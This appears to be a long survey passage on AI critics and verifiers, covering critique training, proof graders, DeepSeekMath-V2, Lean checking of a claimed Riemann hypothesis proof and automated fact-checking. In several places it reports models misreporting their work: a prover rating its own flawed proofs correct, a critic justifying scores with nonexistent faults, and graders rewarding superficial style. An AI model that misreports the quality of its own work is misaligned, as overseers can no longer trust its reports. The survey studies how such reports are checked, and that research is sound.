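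Summaries are still an easy case, because readers had the original text to check against and the task took them about ten minutes at most. Most of the extra complaints were about minor faults or things the summary had left out. People's own critiques were also still substantially more helpful than the model's.

### Recognising a flaw and describing it

Saunders and colleagues found that a model's estimates of whether its own summaries were flawed were a better guide for choosing between two of them than its critiques were. To choose by critique, they had a person rate the severity of each criticism, counting an invalid one as the mildest, and kept the summary with the milder criticism. They measured the gap between recognising flaws and describing them as the difference in quality between the summaries that the two methods kept.

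Suppose a model summarises a story twice. Summary A gives the wrong ending, while B is nearly perfect. The model puts the chance of a flaw at 70% for A and 30% for B, so the estimates favour B. But its critique of A contains only a suggestion to mention the setting, while its critique of B points out a missing minor character. If a person comparing the critiques thinks the missing character matters slightly more, the critiques favour A. The model's estimate for A reflected something that its critique left out.

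The researchers repeated the comparison on three tasks where a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

| Task | What a valid critique has to name | Which chose better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A real flaw | Estimates |
| Finding true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions | A condition that the answer breaks | Estimates |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
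| Answering multiple-choice questions about a text | A wrong answer and the right one | Critiques |

The gap therefore depends on the task, and unspoken knowledge of flaws is only one possible cause. A model might recognise a writing style that tends to go with poor summaries, which would improve its estimates without giving it a flaw to report. However, for summaries, the critiques did worse than the estimates even with the advantage of a person removing the invalid ones. These 2022 models learned critique only by imitating people, so the gap may be a different size now.

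Such a gap matters little when tests exist. If a model gives a program a 70% chance of being wrong, a developer can run tests until something fails. A lawyer who learns only that a memo is 70% likely to be wrong, with no specific complaint to look up, has to reread the whole memo. If the lawyer finds nothing, there is no way to tell whether the model was mistaken or the lawyer missed the error.

Hu and Chong rewarded only correct verdicts, which doesn't directly address this gap. *Critique to Verify* (2025) gets training examples that name specific errors by having a small model critique attempts at problems with known solutions. But a legal memo or a business plan rarely comes with a correct version for comparison.

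### From critiquing code to solving puzzles

Practice at critique can improve a model's work outside code. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small coding model on a mix of two tasks. For 80% of the training problems, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for the share of tests they passed. For the other 20%, it critiqued another model's program and gave a verdict, earning a reward if the verdict matched the test results.

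This model averaged 52.8% on four kinds of logic puzzle after critique training, compared with 48.8% after ordinary training on the same problems and 46.7% before either. Critique training helped with all four kinds, including zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house.

But solving a puzzle is different from reviewing a solution, and the model was poor at reviewing its own finished code. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten solutions to each programming problem and 64 critiques of each solution, then kept the solution with the most favourable verdicts, which brought no improvement. They think the training made the model check its work more thoroughly before answering, and its reasoning did become longer. More careful problem solving probably explains the gains on puzzles better than a general skill in critique does.

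### Critiques from another field

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, used critiques as warnings. They collected wrong answers from small models and had a stronger model write a critique of each. They then put up to five of these critiques in a larger model's prompt before it answered a new question. They did this for mathematics and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, then tried each field's critiques on the other:

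| What the prompt contained | Score in mathematics | Score in science |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct examples, no critiques | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Critiques from the other field | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Critiques from both fields | 59.5 | 74.1 |
| Critiques from the same field | 59.7 | 74.4 |

Critiques from the other field gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two fields share some failures, such as incorrect assumptions, missing constraints and skipped steps. They think other failures, such as misapplied formulas and confused scientific concepts, are specific to one field. This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't separate one type of failure from another.

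The differences are also small. Same-field critiques were 1.3 points better in mathematics, and one of the two tests behind that average has a margin of error of nearly five points. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels that matched critiques to a model's likely mistakes. With the mismatched critiques, the average score on the same mathematics tests was still 57.3, so about half of the gain from the science critiques may come from having any critiques at all.

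Critiques also helped more when they described mistakes by models from the same family as the larger model. When the larger model was from the Qwen family, critiques of Llama mistakes gave only about half the benefit of critiques of Qwen mistakes, and the same was true with the families swapped. A critic trained on one model's errors may therefore be less useful for another model's work, even in the same field.

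### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

At least one large model's training already relies on transfer from checkable tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its K2 model on subjective tasks such as creative writing. K2 compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria, and its preferences provide the reward. Moonshot calls this part of the system a critic, but it is a judge model because it ranks answers.

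K2 first learns to judge from collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge with K2's attempts at tasks where a program can check the result. Moonshot gives mathematics and competition coding as examples of such tasks, and writing a research report as an example of one that a program usually can't check. It hopes that practice at judging checkable tasks will also improve the model's judgement of tasks that can't be checked this way.

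A direct test would compare two copies of K2 that differed only in whether the judge received these updates, and see which agreed better with expert readers of essays and reports. The closest evidence comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), in which Yin, Fu and colleagues trained models to answer questions rather than judge answers. They trained a small model on 5,000 prompts at a time, separately varying the kind of prompt and whether the reward came from an answer key or a reward model.

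| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems with an answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems with a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, without using any answer keys. Training with answer keys kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Mathematics training also improved conversation, but only to about half the level that chat training reached. Far more training with a verifier didn't close this gap: another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 on conversation.

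The conversation scores are less reliable than the mathematics scores because they come from a judge model. For example, the judge and the reward model might both give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. Yin and colleagues tested for this on a second conversation test, and chat training still led clearly after they adjusted for length and formatting. If judges learn the way answering models do, K2's training on checkable tasks would somewhat improve its judgement of essays, but it couldn't replace training on essays.

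Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tested how well a model judged other answers before and after mathematics training. They trained a very small model on 30 competition problems without an answer key, rewarding whichever answer most of its attempts agreed on. Its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones went from 67.8% to 66.8%. Adding a reward based on patterns in the model's uncertainty brought this up to 68.0%, but adding a random reward gave the same result. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the basic training didn't raise the model's average score in mathematics and science either, so there was little improvement to carry over.

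Researchers can also avoid relying on transfer by training critics directly on the kind of work they will critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this for creative writing and research tasks, with a larger model as the judge. But the training then depends on that model's judgments, which are among the weakest sources of ground truth.

### Habits of checking and knowledge of a field

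Skill at spotting contradictions, missing conditions and skipped steps probably transfers better than other parts of critique, because programs and proofs contain similar errors to those in other work. A critic needs no legal training to notice that a memo gives two dates for the same contract, states a condition on one page and ignores it on the next, or jumps from "the clause is valid" to "the employer will win". The results from Wu and colleagues and the puzzle scores from Ruan and colleagues fit this view, although both measure how well models solve problems rather than how well they critique.

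Practice at critiquing code doesn't teach a model the facts of another field. In the non-compete memo, the lawyer may have missed that a statute where the engineer lives overrides the contract's choice of law. A critic can find this mistake only if it knows the statute or looks it up, and practice on Python bugs won't help with either. A large model may know the statute from its general training, so a critic trained on code could still review the memo well without the code training having helped.

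Fields also differ in what counts as a fault. A function that crashes on one rare input has a bug, and a theorem with one counterexample is false. But a lawyer who writes that courts usually enforce a clause hasn't made a mistake just because one court refused to. A critic that applied the programmer's standard would report the lawyer's statement as an error, and would object to every forecast in a business plan because nobody has proved it.

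Saunders and colleagues doubt that subjective work has a single standard. If readers want different things, every answer may draw valid criticism from some of them. A critic could still help by listing many possible faults and letting each reader decide which ones matter.

OpenAI's method of training a critic on planted errors may transfer to other work better than the critic itself, because planting errors doesn't require a test that a computer can run. A lawyer can put a subtle mistake into a sound memo and write down what it is. The lawyer then supplies the knowledge of the field and decides what counts as a mistake.

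## Can a model check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language?

A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of what its readers think, which makes it more like a program than a legal argument or a business plan. But a computer can't run a proof written in ordinary language, so someone has to read it and decide whether each step follows from the ones before.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the proof is correct. Suppose a problem asks for every prime *p* such that *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are also prime. A student tries every prime up to 100, finds that only 3 works, and concludes that 3 is the only solution. The answer is right, but the student has shown nothing about larger primes. A proof could use the fact that one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi,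 Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often make the student's mistake, and that they also assume what they are supposed to prove, add convenient assumptions and cite theorems that don't exist. Many problems ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to check.

Experts can grade proofs, but the work is slow and they sometimes disagree. Scientific American describes mathematicians who spent two days at Harvard grading AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline. How much justification a step needs is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether the step is false.

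### How a proof grader works

A proof grader is a judge model that scores proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) studies what helps proof graders agree with experts. The researchers collected 145 problems from six competitions and had three models attempt each one. Five experts scored the 435 solutions from 0 to 7, the usual scale at mathematical olympiads. When more than one expert scored the same solution, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

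The experts used a marking scheme, which lists how many points each part of a proof earns. One scheme gives two points for proving a key lemma, allows at most five points in total if the lemma's proof is flawed, and gives nothing for merely naming theorems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.

Ma and colleagues then tried six models as graders, giving them different materials. The table shows how far three of them were from the experts' scores, on average:

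| What the grader saw besides the problem and the proof | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.37 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.83 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 2.20 |

Without these materials, the graders were too generous, especially to bad proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. Taking the median of five separate o3 gradings with both materials brought the average error down to 0.93.

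This grader was good at choosing between proofs. When it chose one of 16 attempts at each problem, experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points. Always choosing the best attempt would have averaged 4.62, and the choices of a grader that only answered "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

A marking scheme helps partly by showing how the experts distribute points, which is different from recognising errors. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme from the one the experts had used, its scores moved further from the experts' scores. Mahdavi and colleagues asked only whether a proof was correct, and found that a marking scheme made little difference to the answer. Even the best grader in the ProofBench study sometimes gave credit for an impressive-looking method whose central claim was false, or treated a fatal error as a missing detail.

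### Proofs with planted errors

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves, as OpenAI's contractors did. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each faulty version, they picked a target score at random, then added errors that would lower the solution to that score under the marking scheme, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions, which were published in October 2026.

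The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It counts a four-point difference sixteen times as heavily as a one-point difference. The two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Results varied widely between models. With both materials and a majority vote over 16 gradings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.45, Qwen3.5-27B 0.30 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. Some small models did worse with the extra materials because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

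Ospanov and colleagues improved some of these scores by making the model argue for each possible grade. The same model then rates how fair each argument is, and an algorithm assigns further attempts to grades that look promising or have had few attempts. This raised Gemini 3 Pro to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash only to 0.66. The method also needs a reference solution, so nobody can use it on a proof of a new theorem.

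The difference between 0.66 and 0.76 on 48 proofs of six problems is too small to show that experts are better than the best of these graders. The drop to 0.53 without a reference solution is more important, because a referee of new mathematics doesn't have one.

### Graders that respond to style

A grader can agree with experts without understanding any mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this by testing a rule on a large collection of graded proofs. The rule rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts any other proof only if it contains a row of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often got geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with dashes.

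How well a model grades proofs also depends heavily on its instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues tested several prompts on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 204 competition proofs. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

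Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Under a third prompt, training the model to match human verdicts raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. To test whether the model had become better at mathematics, the researchers had it judge solutions to problems with known answers. Half of the solutions were right and half were wrong. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so accepting one is a mistake.

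Before training, the model accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers and about 44% of those with wrong answers, the second figure being inferred from its other scores. After training, it accepted 17% and about 10%. Some of the extra rejections may have been justified, since a right answer can come from bad reasoning, but the model had mostly become stricter about everything. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to notice features such as missing justifications without getting much better at judging the mathematics.

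### Finding the wrong step

An author can't tell from a score what to fix. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Marking the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours. The mathematicians marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked support or relied on an earlier wrong step.

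The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. They scored each by averaging its accuracy on right and wrong cases, so that a checker which accepted everything would get 50% for judging steps or whole solutions:

| Checker | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
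| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |

The weak checkers accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's results imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. Even GPT-5 was much better at recognizing that a solution was flawed than at finding the first error.

### Checking the critic's complaints

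The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic to write down a proof's faults and then give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the critic first earned a reward that depended only on how close its score was to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If an expert scored a proof 0.5, the critic earned a reward of 1 for giving the same score and 0.5 for giving either of the other two scores. As with Hu and Chong's critic of code, the reward did not depend on whether the faults the critic reported were real.

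DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the critic's reviews, and trained a second model to do the same by checking whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the original reward by the second model's grade, so a correct score justified by nonexistent faults could receive no reward. The average grade of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same model provided both the training reward and these grades, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning what that model grades highly.

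Another problem was that a model asked to write a proof and review it tended to call its own work correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. DeepSeek trained the prover with a reward that combines both tasks:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of own score × quality of own review

A worthless proof scores 0 if the prover rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the prover rates it worthless and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate review scores 1. The prover therefore scores higher by reporting a fault than by hiding it, and higher still by fixing it.

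As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The critic reviewed each proof many times, and the second model checked every review that reported a fault. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews supported, or full marks if the second model confirmed no faults. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that in spot checks the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

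Experts judged that the finished model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For these hard problems, the model kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate reviews or it ran out of rounds. Every proof that the experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 reviews.

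Repeated reviews are good at catching errors that a model detects only occasionally. If each review has an independent 5% chance of finding an error, at least one of 64 reviews will find it 96% of the time. But if the model treats a false lemma as true, each review may have no chance of finding the error, in which case more reviews won't help.

### Searching published papers for counterexamples

Newer models can find errors in research mathematics without a reference solution. In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, published the results of a search for errors in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Tim Gehrunger, one of the study's five authors, describes it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from each paper and looked for explicit counterexamples. MathArena then verified each counterexample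 and sorted it by how serious a problem it revealed.

| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, though the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

A counterexample is much easier to check than a claim that a step in the proof is wrong. If a theorem covers all whole numbers and fails for 12, a reader only has to work through that one case. But the search for counterexamples can't find a flawed proof of a true theorem, so major flaws in proofs could be more common than these figures suggest.

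The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 older papers and 2 newer ones. If the true rate had stayed the same, the newer group would contain two or fewer of these 41 papers only about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the size of the drop is uncertain, because 2 of 137 newer papers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found, as many colleagues had told him they do. The table is consistent with this, since major errors fell by three quarters while literal gaps fell by only about a fifth, and authors have more reason to fix a false theorem than an imprecise sentence. But if authors use the same kind of model as the study did, they remove the same errors that the study can detect. Errors that such models miss could be as common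 as before.

He also suggests that models may have trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged using AI. A persuasive proof is less of a problem when the model is searching for counterexamples, because a counterexample refutes the theorem however well the proof reads. But a model may search less thoroughly if the proof is persuasive, or AI-assisted papers may contain more technical theorems that are harder to test.

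The two groups of papers may also differ in subject. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare papers from the same field and month, with and without a prior AI check, or have experts read a sample of the papers in which the model found nothing.

### Translating prose into Lean

A model can translate a prose proof into Lean and have a program check every step, instead of judging the proof directly. If the translation fails, the proof may be wrong, or the model may have been unable to translate it. A successful translation can also hide an error in the original. If a proof divides by *a* − *b* without showing that *a* and *b* differ, a capable model may see how to prove that they differ, add the missing argument and produce a Lean proof that passes. The theorem is then proved, but the prose still has a gap that nobody has told its author about.

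*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) had to avoid such silent repairs because it checks students' proofs, and students need to know whether their own reasoning works. It translates each step into Lean and then back into ordinary language. Students can then notice a mistranslation without knowing Lean, although they still have to compare the two versions themselves.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, make the same distinction in a system where models write a prose proof and then a Lean version. A person confirms that both versions have the same premises and conclusion, and Lean checks the steps. They point out that this shows only that the Lean proof is correct, so the prose version could still be wrong.

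OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and published a Lean proof alongside the written one. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean check is therefore no evidence that the written proof is correct.

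### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

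On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres reports. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced the next day that the proof was correct. They had checked four conditions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier as questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks:

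| Condition | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had read and vetted Mathlib's version |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's version |
| The proof is valid | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted the exported proof |

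The fourth condition called for independent checkers because of bugs like the one behind the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Trail of Bits, that bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled the proof's 175,187 files with that version. Other programmers wrote the independent checkers in different languages, so the checkers are unlikely to share a bug with Lean. Two of them also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent.

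Computers checked the last three conditions, but only people could judge the first, by reading the statement. In words, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Some mistakes in a formal statement would come to light because they make the statement impossible to prove. If Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis had left out the exception for −2, −4 and so on, it would be false, because the zeta function is zero there, and no valid proof could exist. A statement that covers too little is more dangerous. If the hypothesis were limited to numbers with a real part above 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, it would be true and easy to prove, and every checker would accept the proof.

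The statements a person has to read are short compared with the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state Alpöge's results, removing each clause to see what it excludes. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, which experts had vetted before the proof existed. But Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim about the zeta function to a family of related functions, and three of those statements were new. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and explained why all five main theorems are stated correctly.

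Research problems often lack a formal statement that experts have read. When Epoch AI, a research group, assembled 68 open problems in Lean to test models, 50 already had formal statements. Epoch had AI write statements for the other 18 and warned that these statements might contain errors, since its staff were not Lean experts.

The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but doesn't help anyone understand why. Within days, Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright, so a reader can't yet check the theorem from the guide alone, although the Lean proof is complete.

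### A 940-page proof in prose

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI over 12 years. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that Vakil released it before a planned year of editing and review. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already been reading it for months.

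Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, which they had found using different AI models. The reports came quickly for a text far longer than any competition solution. But they don't show how many of the reported problems were false alarms, or whether Masullo could repair the real ones.

Alpöge's proof ruled out a counterexample to Masullo's main theorem, so the models' users had to look for a false intermediate claim or a step that didn't follow. An expert then had to decide whether each reported problem was real.

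## Can a model check factual claims against sources?

Checking a factual claim means finding evidence elsewhere and deciding whether to trust it, whereas a written proof contains the reasoning to be judged. Researchers have automated fact-checking by splitting a text into single claims and searching for evidence on each one. Checking the references in a scientific paper or the cases cited in a legal filing is a narrower task, because the text names the documents to look up.

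### The standard procedure

Suppose a model writes this paragraph about an invented bridge:

> Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. Its designer, Edith Marlow, also designed the town's railway station. It is the finest bridge in the county and carried 9,000 vehicles a day in 2019. The council closed it in 2021.

The checker splits the paragraph into single claims and drops "the finest bridge in the county", which is an opinion. It rewrites the other claims so that each makes sense alone, because a search for "it carried 9,000 vehicles a day" could turn up any road in the world. Then it searches for evidence and labels each claim:

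| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 | A newspaper report of the opening | Supported |
| Edith Marlow designed Harrow Bridge | The signed drawings | Supported |
| Edith Marlow designed Harrow railway station | Railway records naming another architect | Refuted |
| Harrow Bridge carried 9,000 vehicles a day in 2019 | A traffic count from 2016 | Undecided |
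| The council closed Harrow Bridge in 2021 | The council's minutes | Supported |

The labels need exact rules. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs a judge model to label a claim supported only if the evidence establishes all of it, and refuted if a passage contradicts any important part. It labels any other claim as not having enough evidence. A measurement from another year doesn't refute a claim by itself, so the 2016 traffic count leaves the fourth claim undecided.

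The paragraph's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports:

score = supported claims / claims checked = 3/5 = 60%.

A second checker might pick out only the opening and closing dates. It would find evidence for both and give the same paragraph 100%. That is why a measure of coverage is needed as well:

coverage = claims checked / checkable claims in the text.

The second checker's coverage is 2/5, or 40%, which shows that its perfect score leaves out most of the paragraph. Coverage doesn't measure whether the paragraph omits anything important, so a model that wrote only "Harrow Bridge opened in 1931" would get 100% on both measures.

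### Searching less and checking more

The method is only a few years old, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues recount in *EAVer* (2026). FActScore introduced the score in 2023, SAFE added web searches in 2024, and VeriScore then left out claims that nobody could check. These systems check each claim separately, so they often repeat searches. In the *EAVer* tests, SAFE made 107 searches per text.

Zheng and colleagues trained small models to run the whole procedure. Their system, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or event and searches only if it is unsure about a claim in the group. It keeps short notes on what it finds so it can use them for later claims.

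The table gives results on a human-labelled benchmark. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so a checker can't score well by accepting every claim.

| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | None | 54.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 72.2 | 42% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
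| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer is much cheaper than earlier systems, but on a second benchmark it scored 73.4 and accepted 42% of the unsupported claims. The study didn't give Claude a search tool, so the table doesn't show how well a strong model would do with one.

EAVer was right about 85% of the claims it was confident about and 80% of those least familiar to it, but only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it. An obscure name leads to a narrower search and better evidence.

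### When splitting changes the claim

A model can change a claim while splitting the text. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitting model turns it into a statement about his date of birth that passes the check, the text gets credit for something it got wrong. Splitting can also remove a condition or a speaker. If "An engineer warned that the bridge might collapse" becomes "The bridge might collapse", the engineer's report is no longer enough to settle the claim, because the claim is now about the bridge rather than the warning.

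Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. Before their model splits a sentence, it identifies such links, including who said something, what caused it and what it excludes. Each claim must follow from the original sentence, make sense alone and be checkable, and the claims together must cover everything checkable in the sentence. Each claim should also be about as detailed as the checker can handle.

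In the same study, the average number of claims that existing methods split text into ranged from 1.66 to 22.92. If a text contains one error, a method that splits it into two claims will score it 50%, while one that splits it into 23 will score it 96%. Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, even when every claim is labeled correctly.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks most sentences whole. It maps which people, things and dates a sentence connects, and checks the connections separately only if the map is complicated. If some connections remain undecided, it rewrites them as new claims and searches again.

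A checker's score here is its coverage multiplied by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so accepting everything gives 50%). ElementCheck's best average score was 65.9%, from 93.6% coverage and 70.4% balanced accuracy. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, SAFE scored 51.6%. FastFact had better balanced accuracy than SAFE but covered only 44% of the sentences, so it scored 26.1%.

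Searching again helped much more than collecting more evidence at the start. In a version that checked every sentence the same way, ten search results gave a balanced accuracy of 55%. Twenty results gave 54%, and passages from full web pages gave 51%, perhaps because they contained more irrelevant material. When the system used ten results and searched again for whatever was still undecided, balanced accuracy rose to 70%, and the system caught 52% of the unsupported sentences, up from 16%.

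### Bad sources and missing sources

A source can support a claim and still be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a checker also has to look at the rest of the literature.

Researchers tested automated fact-checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. Both rely on short search results, and they recognised only about 40% of the supported claims, because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. The researchers' own checker asks follow-up questions about each document it finds. It judged 83.4% of the claims correctly with GPT-4.1, the model the other two also used, and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350.

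Several sources may also repeat a single mistake. If three newspapers copy a wrong opening date from one press release, a checker that counts articles will find three confirmations. *GauntletScore* (2026) counts evidence with a shared origin only once, and accepts a contradiction only if two of its readers agree on it. It scored 79.51 on LLM-AggreFact, level with the best published system. But the benchmark supplies the document for each claim, so the score is little evidence that the system can recognise copied sources on the open web.

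*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives AI agents written rules based on the skills of expert fact-checkers. The rules sort sources into four levels of reliability, explain how to tell whether sources are independent, and require a search for evidence against the claim. They also cover when to stop searching and what to conclude if the search finds nothing.

A checker often finds no source that confirms or contradicts a claim. Nobody may have counted the traffic on Harrow Bridge in 2019, or the count may never have gone online. Treating such claims as unsupported penalises writers who know something obscure, but accepting them lets anyone get away with an invented figure by choosing a subject that nobody writes about.

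Published fact-checks don't fill this gap, because fact-checkers concentrate on claims they suspect are false. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". A true claim is therefore unlikely to have a published check that confirms it. The number of active fact-checking projects has also fallen, from 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026 (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2026).

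When a published fact-check exists, a model can simply copy its verdict. To prevent this in its tests, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used another model to remove every sentence that gave away the conclusion.

### True sentences that mislead together

Suppose a news site publishes this about an invented mayor:

> Mayor Ortiz took office in January 2023 and promised to make the town safer. She hired twelve police officers that spring. Burglaries fell from 400 in 2022 to 300 in 2023.

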